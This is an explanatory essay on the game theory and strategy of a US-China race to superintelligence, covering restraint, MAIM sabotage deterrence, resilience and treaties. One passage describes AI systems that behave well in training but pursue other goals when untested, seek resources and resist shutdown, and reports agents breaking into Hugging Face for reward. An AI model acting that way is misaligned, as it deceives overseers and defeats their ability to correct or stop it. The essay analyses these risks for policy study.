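A guarantee that the other country will hold back solves the problem in the second table but not in the first, where each country would use it to get ahead. With A, B and x as above, a country should hold back if its confidence that the other will do the same is greater than 24 divided by c, the loss from a disaster. If c is 40, it needs to be 60 per cent confident, and if c is 80, only 30 per cent. If c is below 24, no amount of confidence is enough. Verification, meaning inspections or monitoring that reveal cheating, is therefore most useful when governments take the danger seriously but don't trust each other.

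Governments can also change course later, and the threat of a response may keep them honest. Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. Each round passes without AGI with probability p. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the countries earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever they do, restraint lasts when

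c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the numbers from the first table and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a state that cheats gains a one-round head start worth 2.4 points but sets off a race that leaves it 10 points worse off. Restraint is therefore stable, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. It fails once the chance of AGI in each round exceeds about 42 per cent, because the cheating state may win before its rival can respond. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and react, so faster monitoring makes restraint easier to maintain.

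In practice, income from ordinary AI does depend on the pace of development. Suppose each country sets its pace once and keeps it until AGI arrives. Let C be what a country earns in each round if both hold back, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With a disaster cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint holds only if it earns about 1.6 points more per round than acceleration. This seems unlikely, since developers that move faster usually have better products to sell. Even with a disaster cost of 40, restraint fails if a lone accelerator earns 1.8 points more per round. The profits from ordinary AI could therefore sustain a race that neither country would run for AGI alone.

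The game leaves out companies and other countries, and it gives both sides the same chances and payoffs. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds the option of sabotage and finds that in a single round each country sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence resembles the second table, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that people who favour racing already make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. A state would have no urgent need to build superintelligence first without these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions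 imply racing is likely to lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres that it hopes will not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing state might avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either, so nobody would need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, construction and chip purchases would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies could make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot steal the work has more reason to destroy it.

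If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the system they create. A system that could defeat every foreign army would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped control. If progress were fast enough to give a decisive advantage, the methods that controlled weaker systems might also stop working before anyone had developed new ones.

If the builders do keep control, a few people will hold enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. Working out which orders it should refuse would take lawyers, philosophers and public debate, and a hurried, secret project would have little room for them.

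To illustrate the trust dilemma, they give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They also expect verification to be easier than for most weapons. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheats also expose military secrets. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and no army or economy would depend on it yet. They admit this advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

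The conclusion depends heavily on those payoffs. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Restraint is stable only if each also prefers it to racing alone, so the danger of a project without a competitor must outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman show that this danger could be very large, but a government confident in its engineers and its secrecy might disagree.

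One of their own examples shows how a careful government could decide to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. But if going ahead also carried a 12 per cent risk of catastrophic war, the total risk would rise to about 21 per cent and the choice would be reversed. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would also reverse it.

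### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues think the belief that superintelligence might give a state a decisive advantage is enough to make a race dangerous, because a state could lose the race, start a war, or build something nobody can control. They do not assume that superintelligence would give such an advantage.

The United States could lose the race despite its lead in chips. Its official warnings about winning might also persuade China to concentrate its resources on the same goal, making an American victory less likely.

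They are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over computing that seems harmless. But the American government risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A war could also begin by mistake. Governments can count missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, and a country may not know that an enemy has already broken into its networks, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips, so a race would add to the tension in a place where war is already possible.

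The danger of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system may therefore behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards, especially if it can tell when people are testing it. Even without hostility to people, it could seek resources and resist being switched off, because more resources help with almost any goal and a system that is switched off cannot achieve its goals.

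Rendall and colleagues cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. This falls short of showing that a superintelligence would seek power. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review's conclusion, from the same year, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

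Racing makes loss of control more likely by taking time and money away from safety research and hindering cooperation on it between American and Chinese researchers. It also encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. If eight developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about a third.

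### The case for racing anyway

Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essays that safety was a reason to seek a lead in AI. He thought a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe, and that Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, which would make losing the race almost as bad as losing control of AI.

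Rendall and colleagues accept that his fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. They add that his plan requires China to let the United States finish first without attacking, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current one does. These are good objections to the plan, but they don't refute his point that a larger lead leaves more time for testing. That time is only useful if the leader is willing to stop, and racing harder may provoke the rival into narrowing the lead.

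Sarah Kreps fears the ambiguous years before AGI, but that fear is also an argument for getting through them quickly. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks unrestrained competition is itself the danger.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, replies to all such arguments that it does not matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give it the goals they want. That is right if loss of control is nearly certain, but if the risk is 10 per cent, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, who wins matters a great deal in the other 90 per cent of cases.

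The simplest argument for racing is that the other side is already racing. In both tables, a country gets its worst result by holding back while the other accelerates. An American president who thought the race was a terrible idea might still join it if he was sure that China had started.

### What Washington has said

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress that China probably would not wait. Its first recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress has not set up such a programme, and private companies have paid for most of the American effort.

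The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Lawfare quotes it. The plan's stated aims fall far short of ruling the world, but a Chinese official who reads the word "dominance" may reasonably prepare for worse than those aims. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes Trump saying that America started the AI race and "is going to win it".

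Other members of the administration have given reasons for putting speed before caution. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems. According to Lawfare, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people using it. In the RAND game, his claim would mean that c is small compared with the gain from accelerating.

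Trump kept to this position in September 2026, while AI companies were warning about their own products. On 14 September he dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Around the same time he said that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and would stay ahead. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, though he added that the United States would be careful. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Kratsios repeated the point at the Security Council the next day, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation.

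American policy has been less consistent than these speeches. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that it is not always racing. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world would have little reason to sell its rival chips that could help build it.

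### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see nothing like the secrecy and tight control over technology that surrounded the early atomic bomb projects. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China is in such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors work in the technology industry, which benefits when Washington fears falling behind and puts off regulation.

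China's official emphasis on getting AI into use supports the same conclusion. Abraham and colleagues mention that treating development and diffusion as separate goals could change their game. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI. If Chinese leaders agree, they may see much less difference between first and second place than American officials do.

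There is also evidence that China may be pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company aims to build AGI. The government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is compatible with these aims, and the government could direct companies to pursue them. Chinese leaders would also have good reasons to hide a superintelligence project, so their public calls for cooperation are, by themselves, weak evidence that no such project exists.

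Because China is short of chips, a serious attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably have to take computing power away from other uses, and outsiders might notice. Chinese companies are therefore more likely than not pursuing AGI without an all-out national race to superintelligence. That could change within months, particularly if Beijing decides that Washington means what it says about dominance.

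### An exercise with two moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a RAND exercise in which people had to respond to a Chinese race to AGI without knowing whether the prize was real. The participants acted as advisers to the US president. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had just reached AGI and asked for government support.

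The participants had to judge whether either claim was credible. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage and what its long-term benefits would be. They also debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. These are the values of A and B in the RAND game, and the advisers had to make recommendations before they knew them.

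Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants' views on the size of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. How much time they thought the government had to act depended partly on what they meant by "AGI".

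Six runs of an invented crisis cannot show what a real president would do. The scenario also told everyone that China had started to race, which is the belief that matters most. But the exercise shows how much can depend on a technical question that nobody in the room can answer. The participants often suggested more investment and looser energy rules for American developers, and some considered giving them access to classified data. China could see many of these steps as proof that the United States was racing, even if the people who supported them only wanted to keep their options open.

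CNAS (2026) advises American policymakers not to choose between unrestrained competition and unrealistic cooperation. It recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. Better tracking would answer some of the questions the RAND participants asked, but it would reveal less about whether a lead would last, since that depends on what rivals do after AGI arrives.

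### Bengio's reply

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September, Bengio said that AI companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. He told governments not to accept this excuse. Yeni Şafak quotes him as saying that the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies had made. He wanted binding international rules instead of self-regulation.

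Amodei partly confirmed this at the same meeting. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, so at least one of the leading companies thinks it can slow down. But he also said the problem was bigger than any one company. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is free to hold back, but anyone who does so alone loses by it. Bengio's argument is more useful if it means governments can change what the companies stand to gain or lose.

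Suppose the first table describes two American companies, and the government imposes a 25-point fine on any company that accelerates. If the other company holds back, accelerating is now worth 49 and holding back is worth 60. If the other company accelerates, the values are 25 and 26. Holding back is better in both cases, so both companies slow down without having to trust each other.

No government can impose such a fine on both American and Chinese companies. If only the American company faced it, the Chinese one could accelerate and expect 74 points to the American company's 26, which is what opponents of regulation fear. These figures are for two companies that start level. American developers are months ahead and have far more chips, so one that slowed down for safety would probably still have more than the table's 20 per cent chance of being first, at least for a while.

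## Deterring a rival's monopoly, or preparing to live with it

A government may be able to wreck a rival state's AI project, even though it cannot fine the rival for accelerating. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that powerful states would do this rather than let a competitor build superintelligence alone, and that the threat could discourage everyone from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

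A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They regard the bid for dominance as the aggression and the sabotage as self-defence. They also see MAIM as a way to give states some years to set up inspections.

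Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it was an easier target than China or the United States would be. China's first bomb is a closer precedent. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme and raised the possibility of joint action with Moscow, but they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. However, Washington did not expect that bomb to let China dominate the world. A government that expected to lose its own deterrent would have a much stronger reason to attack.

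### Detecting a bid

Satellites and radar can spot a missile launch within minutes and show where it came from. AI projects are partly visible too. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that most developers have weak security against spies. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had already objected that a state might spread its training over many sites or conceal it. Even if a foreign government can see the buildings, it may not be able to tell how dangerous the system inside them is.

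The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can greatly improve a finished model with extra training and better tools. Jason Ross Arnold makes poor visibility his main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

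False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 out of 400 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. If a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of the real bids and wrongly suspects only 5 per cent of the others, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 19 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about half the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had given it a name. They are right, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage and prepared the attacks can act more quickly on a false alarm. Better monitoring would help under any policy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of tracking AI compute, though counting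 a rival's chips wouldn't reveal what they were being used for.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to activity it cannot detect without inspections.

### Agreeing on a red line

In nuclear deterrence, the line that triggers retaliation is a nuclear attack, and a state can't cross it gradually. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible route to dominance and that it raises the risk of losing control of the resulting AI.

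But companies are approaching this line in small steps. OpenAI researchers' use of AI grew enormously between February and August 2026, yet no single day would have justified an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes a little at a time and never gives its opponent a clear reason to respond. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects to comparing AI to the Manhattan Project on similar grounds, because AI has no clear endpoint like a finished bomb.

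MIRI also fears that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to notice and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would know if the American power grid went down, whereas governments could disagree about whether anything had happened with AI.

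MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other states could see these activities and would have years to respond. Such a rule would also stop much useful AI development, so governments would accept it only if they were very frightened of superintelligence.

### Stopping the project

Sabotage is less reliable than a nuclear missile, which will destroy a city if it reaches it. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI, and AI developers have more ways to recover. They watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restart from an earlier copy.

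Destroying chips would do more damage, but the leader would recover quickly from modest losses. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, losing 11 per cent of the chips sets a developer back by little more than two weeks. An attacker would have to destroy about 72 per cent of them to cause a six-month delay. These figures assume the developer can keep buying chips at the usual rate. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which might hurt a project more than bombing it.

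MIRI reports that players in war games about superintelligence often have the United States and China covertly sabotage each other, which slows both countries without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

A threat of delay may also be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 points, sharing power at 60, and a failed bid for dominance at 55 because of the wasted money. It should try if its chance of success is above about 11 per cent. If a failed bid also led to a wider conflict and was worth only 20 points, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

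Deterrence theorists call the first kind of threat denial, because it makes the project less likely to succeed, and the second kind punishment, because it means the state would suffer for trying. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment to work, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored repeated warnings and attacks, everyone else would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but slowing a bid for dominance achieves less than deterring one.

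### Keeping the response limited

Sabotage is supposed to begin with small attacks and become more severe only if the rival carries on. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists what China could do in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks, then paying American criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centres, and using nuclear weapons. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse might wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years.

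The milder attacks might not work, and the stronger ones could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

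Sending a message also conflicts with avoiding blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot trace it, because developers will still expect their projects to fail. They also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An untraceable attack does this poorly, because the victim may take it for an accident or blame the wrong country, and will not know whose demands to meet.

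Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could wait, knowing it could still retaliate with its surviving weapons. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its only chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of a system based on retaliation. Their argument answers the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it doesn't remove the pressure to act early.

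Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of happening. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which could easily become a major war. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can expect Chinese sabotage without expecting a peaceful result.

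Countries with no hope of catching up may be the most dangerous. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their models, and they offer this as a reason to keep projects vulnerable to sabotage.

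### Root's sabotage game

States might also sabotage each other when nobody is close to dominance. In Philip Root's paper for RAND, the United States and China grow fastest if they cooperate, but in a single round each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each country's economy grows by 6 per cent if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the victim's growth by 3 percentage points and the attacker's by half a point. Each government's score is its own growth minus half of its rival's, because a stronger rival is a threat. The first number in each cell is Country 1's score.

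| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0.25, 4 |
| Country 1 sabotages | 4, 0.25 | 1.25, 1.25 |

Sabotage always adds one point to a country's score, so both countries choose it and grow by 2.5 per cent instead of 6. The result depends on how much they fear each other's growth. If each country subtracted less than a sixth of its rival's growth from its own score, sabotage would lower that score.

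Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough in AGI. He finds that each makes competition worse. The weapons and strikes both make a rival's progress more frightening. The effect of repetition is more surprising, because Abraham and colleagues found that it could help states hold back. In the example above, a country that broke a truce would gain one point in that round and lose 1.75 in every later round of mutual sabotage, so a truce could last if both expected to keep playing. But if one successful attack left the victim too weak to respond, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter it.

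In Root's last version, AI also creates growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could give them a reason to cooperate against proliferation. If terrorists might use a stolen American model to design a pathogen, China would benefit from good American security. Yet MAIM works better when security is imperfect, and criminals could exploit the same weaknesses that rival states would use. Delaney says that MAIM's supporters might want developers to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and attack without missiles.

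### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller suggest that the United States prepare to survive a rival's lead. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, it would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, made it less urgent to fire first, because a country could expect some of its weapons to survive an attack.

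Resilience lowers the reward for racing by making second place better. In the RAND race game from the previous section, with first place worth 100 points and second place 20, a country gained 24 points by accelerating alone, before counting the extra risk of disaster. If resilience raises the value of second place to 60, the gain falls to 12, so a 15-point loss from that risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable. A country can start building resilience without anyone's agreement. By making itself harder to coerce, it also reduces what its rival would gain from coming first.

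Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improved its intelligence gathering, kept pace in AI and made its whole society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others, which would leave time to adapt. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller groups ways to avert attacks on AI projects into defending them, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards such as shared technology. Mazarr's plan relies mostly on defence and reassurance.

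The two strategies conflict over how well a state should protect its data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance, because the rival would no longer be able to stop the state's AI project. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems is much less provocative. A cautious government could protect these first, although the same data centre may eventually both run hospital software and train the next frontier model.

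Preparation would have to start early. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in another RAND exercise wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis began.

### A six-month lead

Suppose State A automates its AI research in January and State B, which has nuclear weapons, expects to do the same in July. State B values remaining independent at 60 points, domination by State A at 0 and a major war at −100. It can attack State A's data centres now, with a 20 per cent chance of starting a war and an 80 per cent chance of restoring the balance and remaining independent. The attack therefore has an expected value of 28 points.

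If State B is unprepared and sees a 60 per cent chance that State A will use its lead to dominate it, waiting is worth only 24 points, so State B attacks. If preparation cuts that chance to 20 per cent, waiting is worth 48 points, and State B does better not to attack. Attacking is the better choice only when the chance of domination is above about 53 per cent.

State B should prepare for what State A can use within six months. New software needs no factory, so cyberattacks are the most immediate danger. State B could keep manual controls at its power stations, store spare transformers, and make sure orders can reach its nuclear forces without computer networks. New submarine sensors or missile defences would probably take State A years to build, by which time State B would have much better AI of its own.

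But State B may not catch up in July. If automation makes research ten times faster in both countries, State B will stay six months behind, and that gap will equal five years of progress at the old pace. State B's defences would then have to hold for much longer than six months, against weapons that kept improving.

State B's leaders also have to trust their preparations. Mueller stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. State B cannot fully test its defences against an AI system it doesn't have. If the true risk has fallen to 20 per cent but its leaders still believe it is 60 per cent, they will attack anyway. Regular exercises and visible backup systems could therefore prevent a war both by reducing the danger and by persuading leaders that it has fallen.

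### What resilience leaves open

Resilience measures such as a backup power grid don't stop a rival's economy from pulling further ahead. In Sytsma's model, a follower has to respond early to have much effect, but a resilient country might feel safe enough to wait. It could then survive every attack and still end up far poorer than the leader and dependent on its technology. Resilience also offers little protection if the leader can manipulate or blackmail the officials in charge of it, or invents a weapon nobody foresaw.

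The risk of losing control of AI is the best argument for MAIM over Rideout. Sabotage might stop a dangerous project before it produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, whereas Rideout would let the project continue. Resilience could limit the damage from a weaker system that escaped, but a superintelligence able to defeat every army would probably get past it. Delaney notes that people who think AI safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of war to force one. Those who think loss of control is much less likely, or who consider nuclear war much worse, have good reason to prefer Rideout.

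### Options for smaller states

Few small countries could credibly threaten to destroy a superpower's AI project, but most could make themselves harder to coerce. For example, a country does not need a frontier AI developer to keep its hospitals running through a cyberattack. Another RAND paper, on building national advantage through resilience, emphasises how societies deploy AI more than how they develop it. It compares building resilience to civil defence and says that firms, local authorities and individuals can all contribute.

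Some small states also have influence over the race. The Netherlands can help restrict the supply of chipmaking machines, and a group of allies could buy AI only from companies that accept inspections. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for making military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Smaller governments could support the cartel by buying only approved systems, though its largest members would probably write the standards.

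Hosting an ally's data centres makes a country more useful to that ally but also gives the ally's enemies a reason to attack it. Under MAIM, a Chinese planner who wanted to delay an American project without striking American soil might choose a site in another country. A government that invites foreign data centres could ask for protection in return, or refuse to let their owners train frontier models there.

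## What these arguments have done to international cooperation

Cooperation needs a rival's consent, unlike precautions a country can take alone, such as storing spare electrical transformers. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the loser has good reasons to refuse. It might still accept some agreements, depending on the problem they address. Sharing the benefits of AI would make second place more bearable. Common limits would let everyone slow down without falling behind. Communication would make a government less likely to mistake a rival's accident or ordinary progress for an attempt to dominate.

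### Sharing the benefits

In the RAND race game, a country that accelerates alone gains 24 points if first place is worth 100 points and second place 20. Suppose both countries sign a treaty that makes the winner hand over 25 points' worth of money, chips or access to its models. First place is then worth 75 and second place 45, and the gain from accelerating alone falls to 9. An expected loss of 10 points from a disaster is now enough to make mutual restraint stable.

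Two evenly matched countries lose nothing on average by signing the treaty, because each expects 60 points either way. A favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning would see its expected score fall from 84 to 69. Even if the treaty prevented a race that would have lowered its score by 10 points, the favourite would still be 5 points worse off. The best time to agree is therefore before anyone knows who is ahead. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2020 when they proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above, say, 1 per cent of world output.

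The winner would also have to keep its promise after winning, when the loser could do little to enforce it. Inspectors can count chips and payments, but they would struggle to tell whether a country is sharing its best model. A follower might therefore refuse such a deal, especially if it had to give up its own developers in return for access that the leader could end overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

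The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Most countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. The nuclear powers have kept theirs. The treaty works as well as it does partly because inspectors can check whether a country is diverting fuel from its reactors. A very capable AI model might help design both medicines and weapons, so a leading state could find it hard to share one use without the other.

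### Common limits

Governments could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place, or the use of AI to do AI research. Training runs are the easiest to quantify. Suppose a treaty bans any run of more than 10^27 calculations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second does about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so finishing a banned run in that time would take about 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a cheat could reach the same capability two years later with about 36,000 chips. The treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would affect more ordinary companies and researchers.

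Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so inspectors would need to see some of the work done on them. Developers would resist, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also be able to copy the model.

Even with perfect inspections, the two sides would have to agree on where to set the limit. If China is seven months behind and both countries stop at the current American level, China can erase the American lead in about seven months. If each stops where it is now, China accepts being behind permanently. A government that expects AI to decide who rules the world will find one of these options intolerable.

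In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty limiting their battleships to a ratio of 5:5:3. Battleships were hard to hide, and the treaty held back an expensive building race for over a decade. But many Japanese naval officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan announced it would leave.

### Warnings and explanations

Communication requires the smallest concessions because neither side gives up chips or models. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous the year before. For AI, governments could report accidents, explain how they test new models, or warn each other before an unusually large training run.

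The hard part is making an explanation believable. Suppose China finds an American AI agent inside the control system of a power station and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it. An American denial should barely change that estimate, since a guilty government would almost certainly deny it too. But suppose the agent stops within an hour of China's call, which would happen 90 per cent of the time after an accident and only 20 per cent of the time during a deliberate attack. China should then lower its estimate to about 9 per cent. A useful channel therefore has to reach people who can find and stop the agent, as well as diplomats who can apologise.

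Communication channels between states also work only if both sides are willing to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A state that leads in AI may be just as unwilling to report an incident that makes its companies look careless, and a state that is behind may suspect that questions about its models are a form of spying.

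### The United Nations

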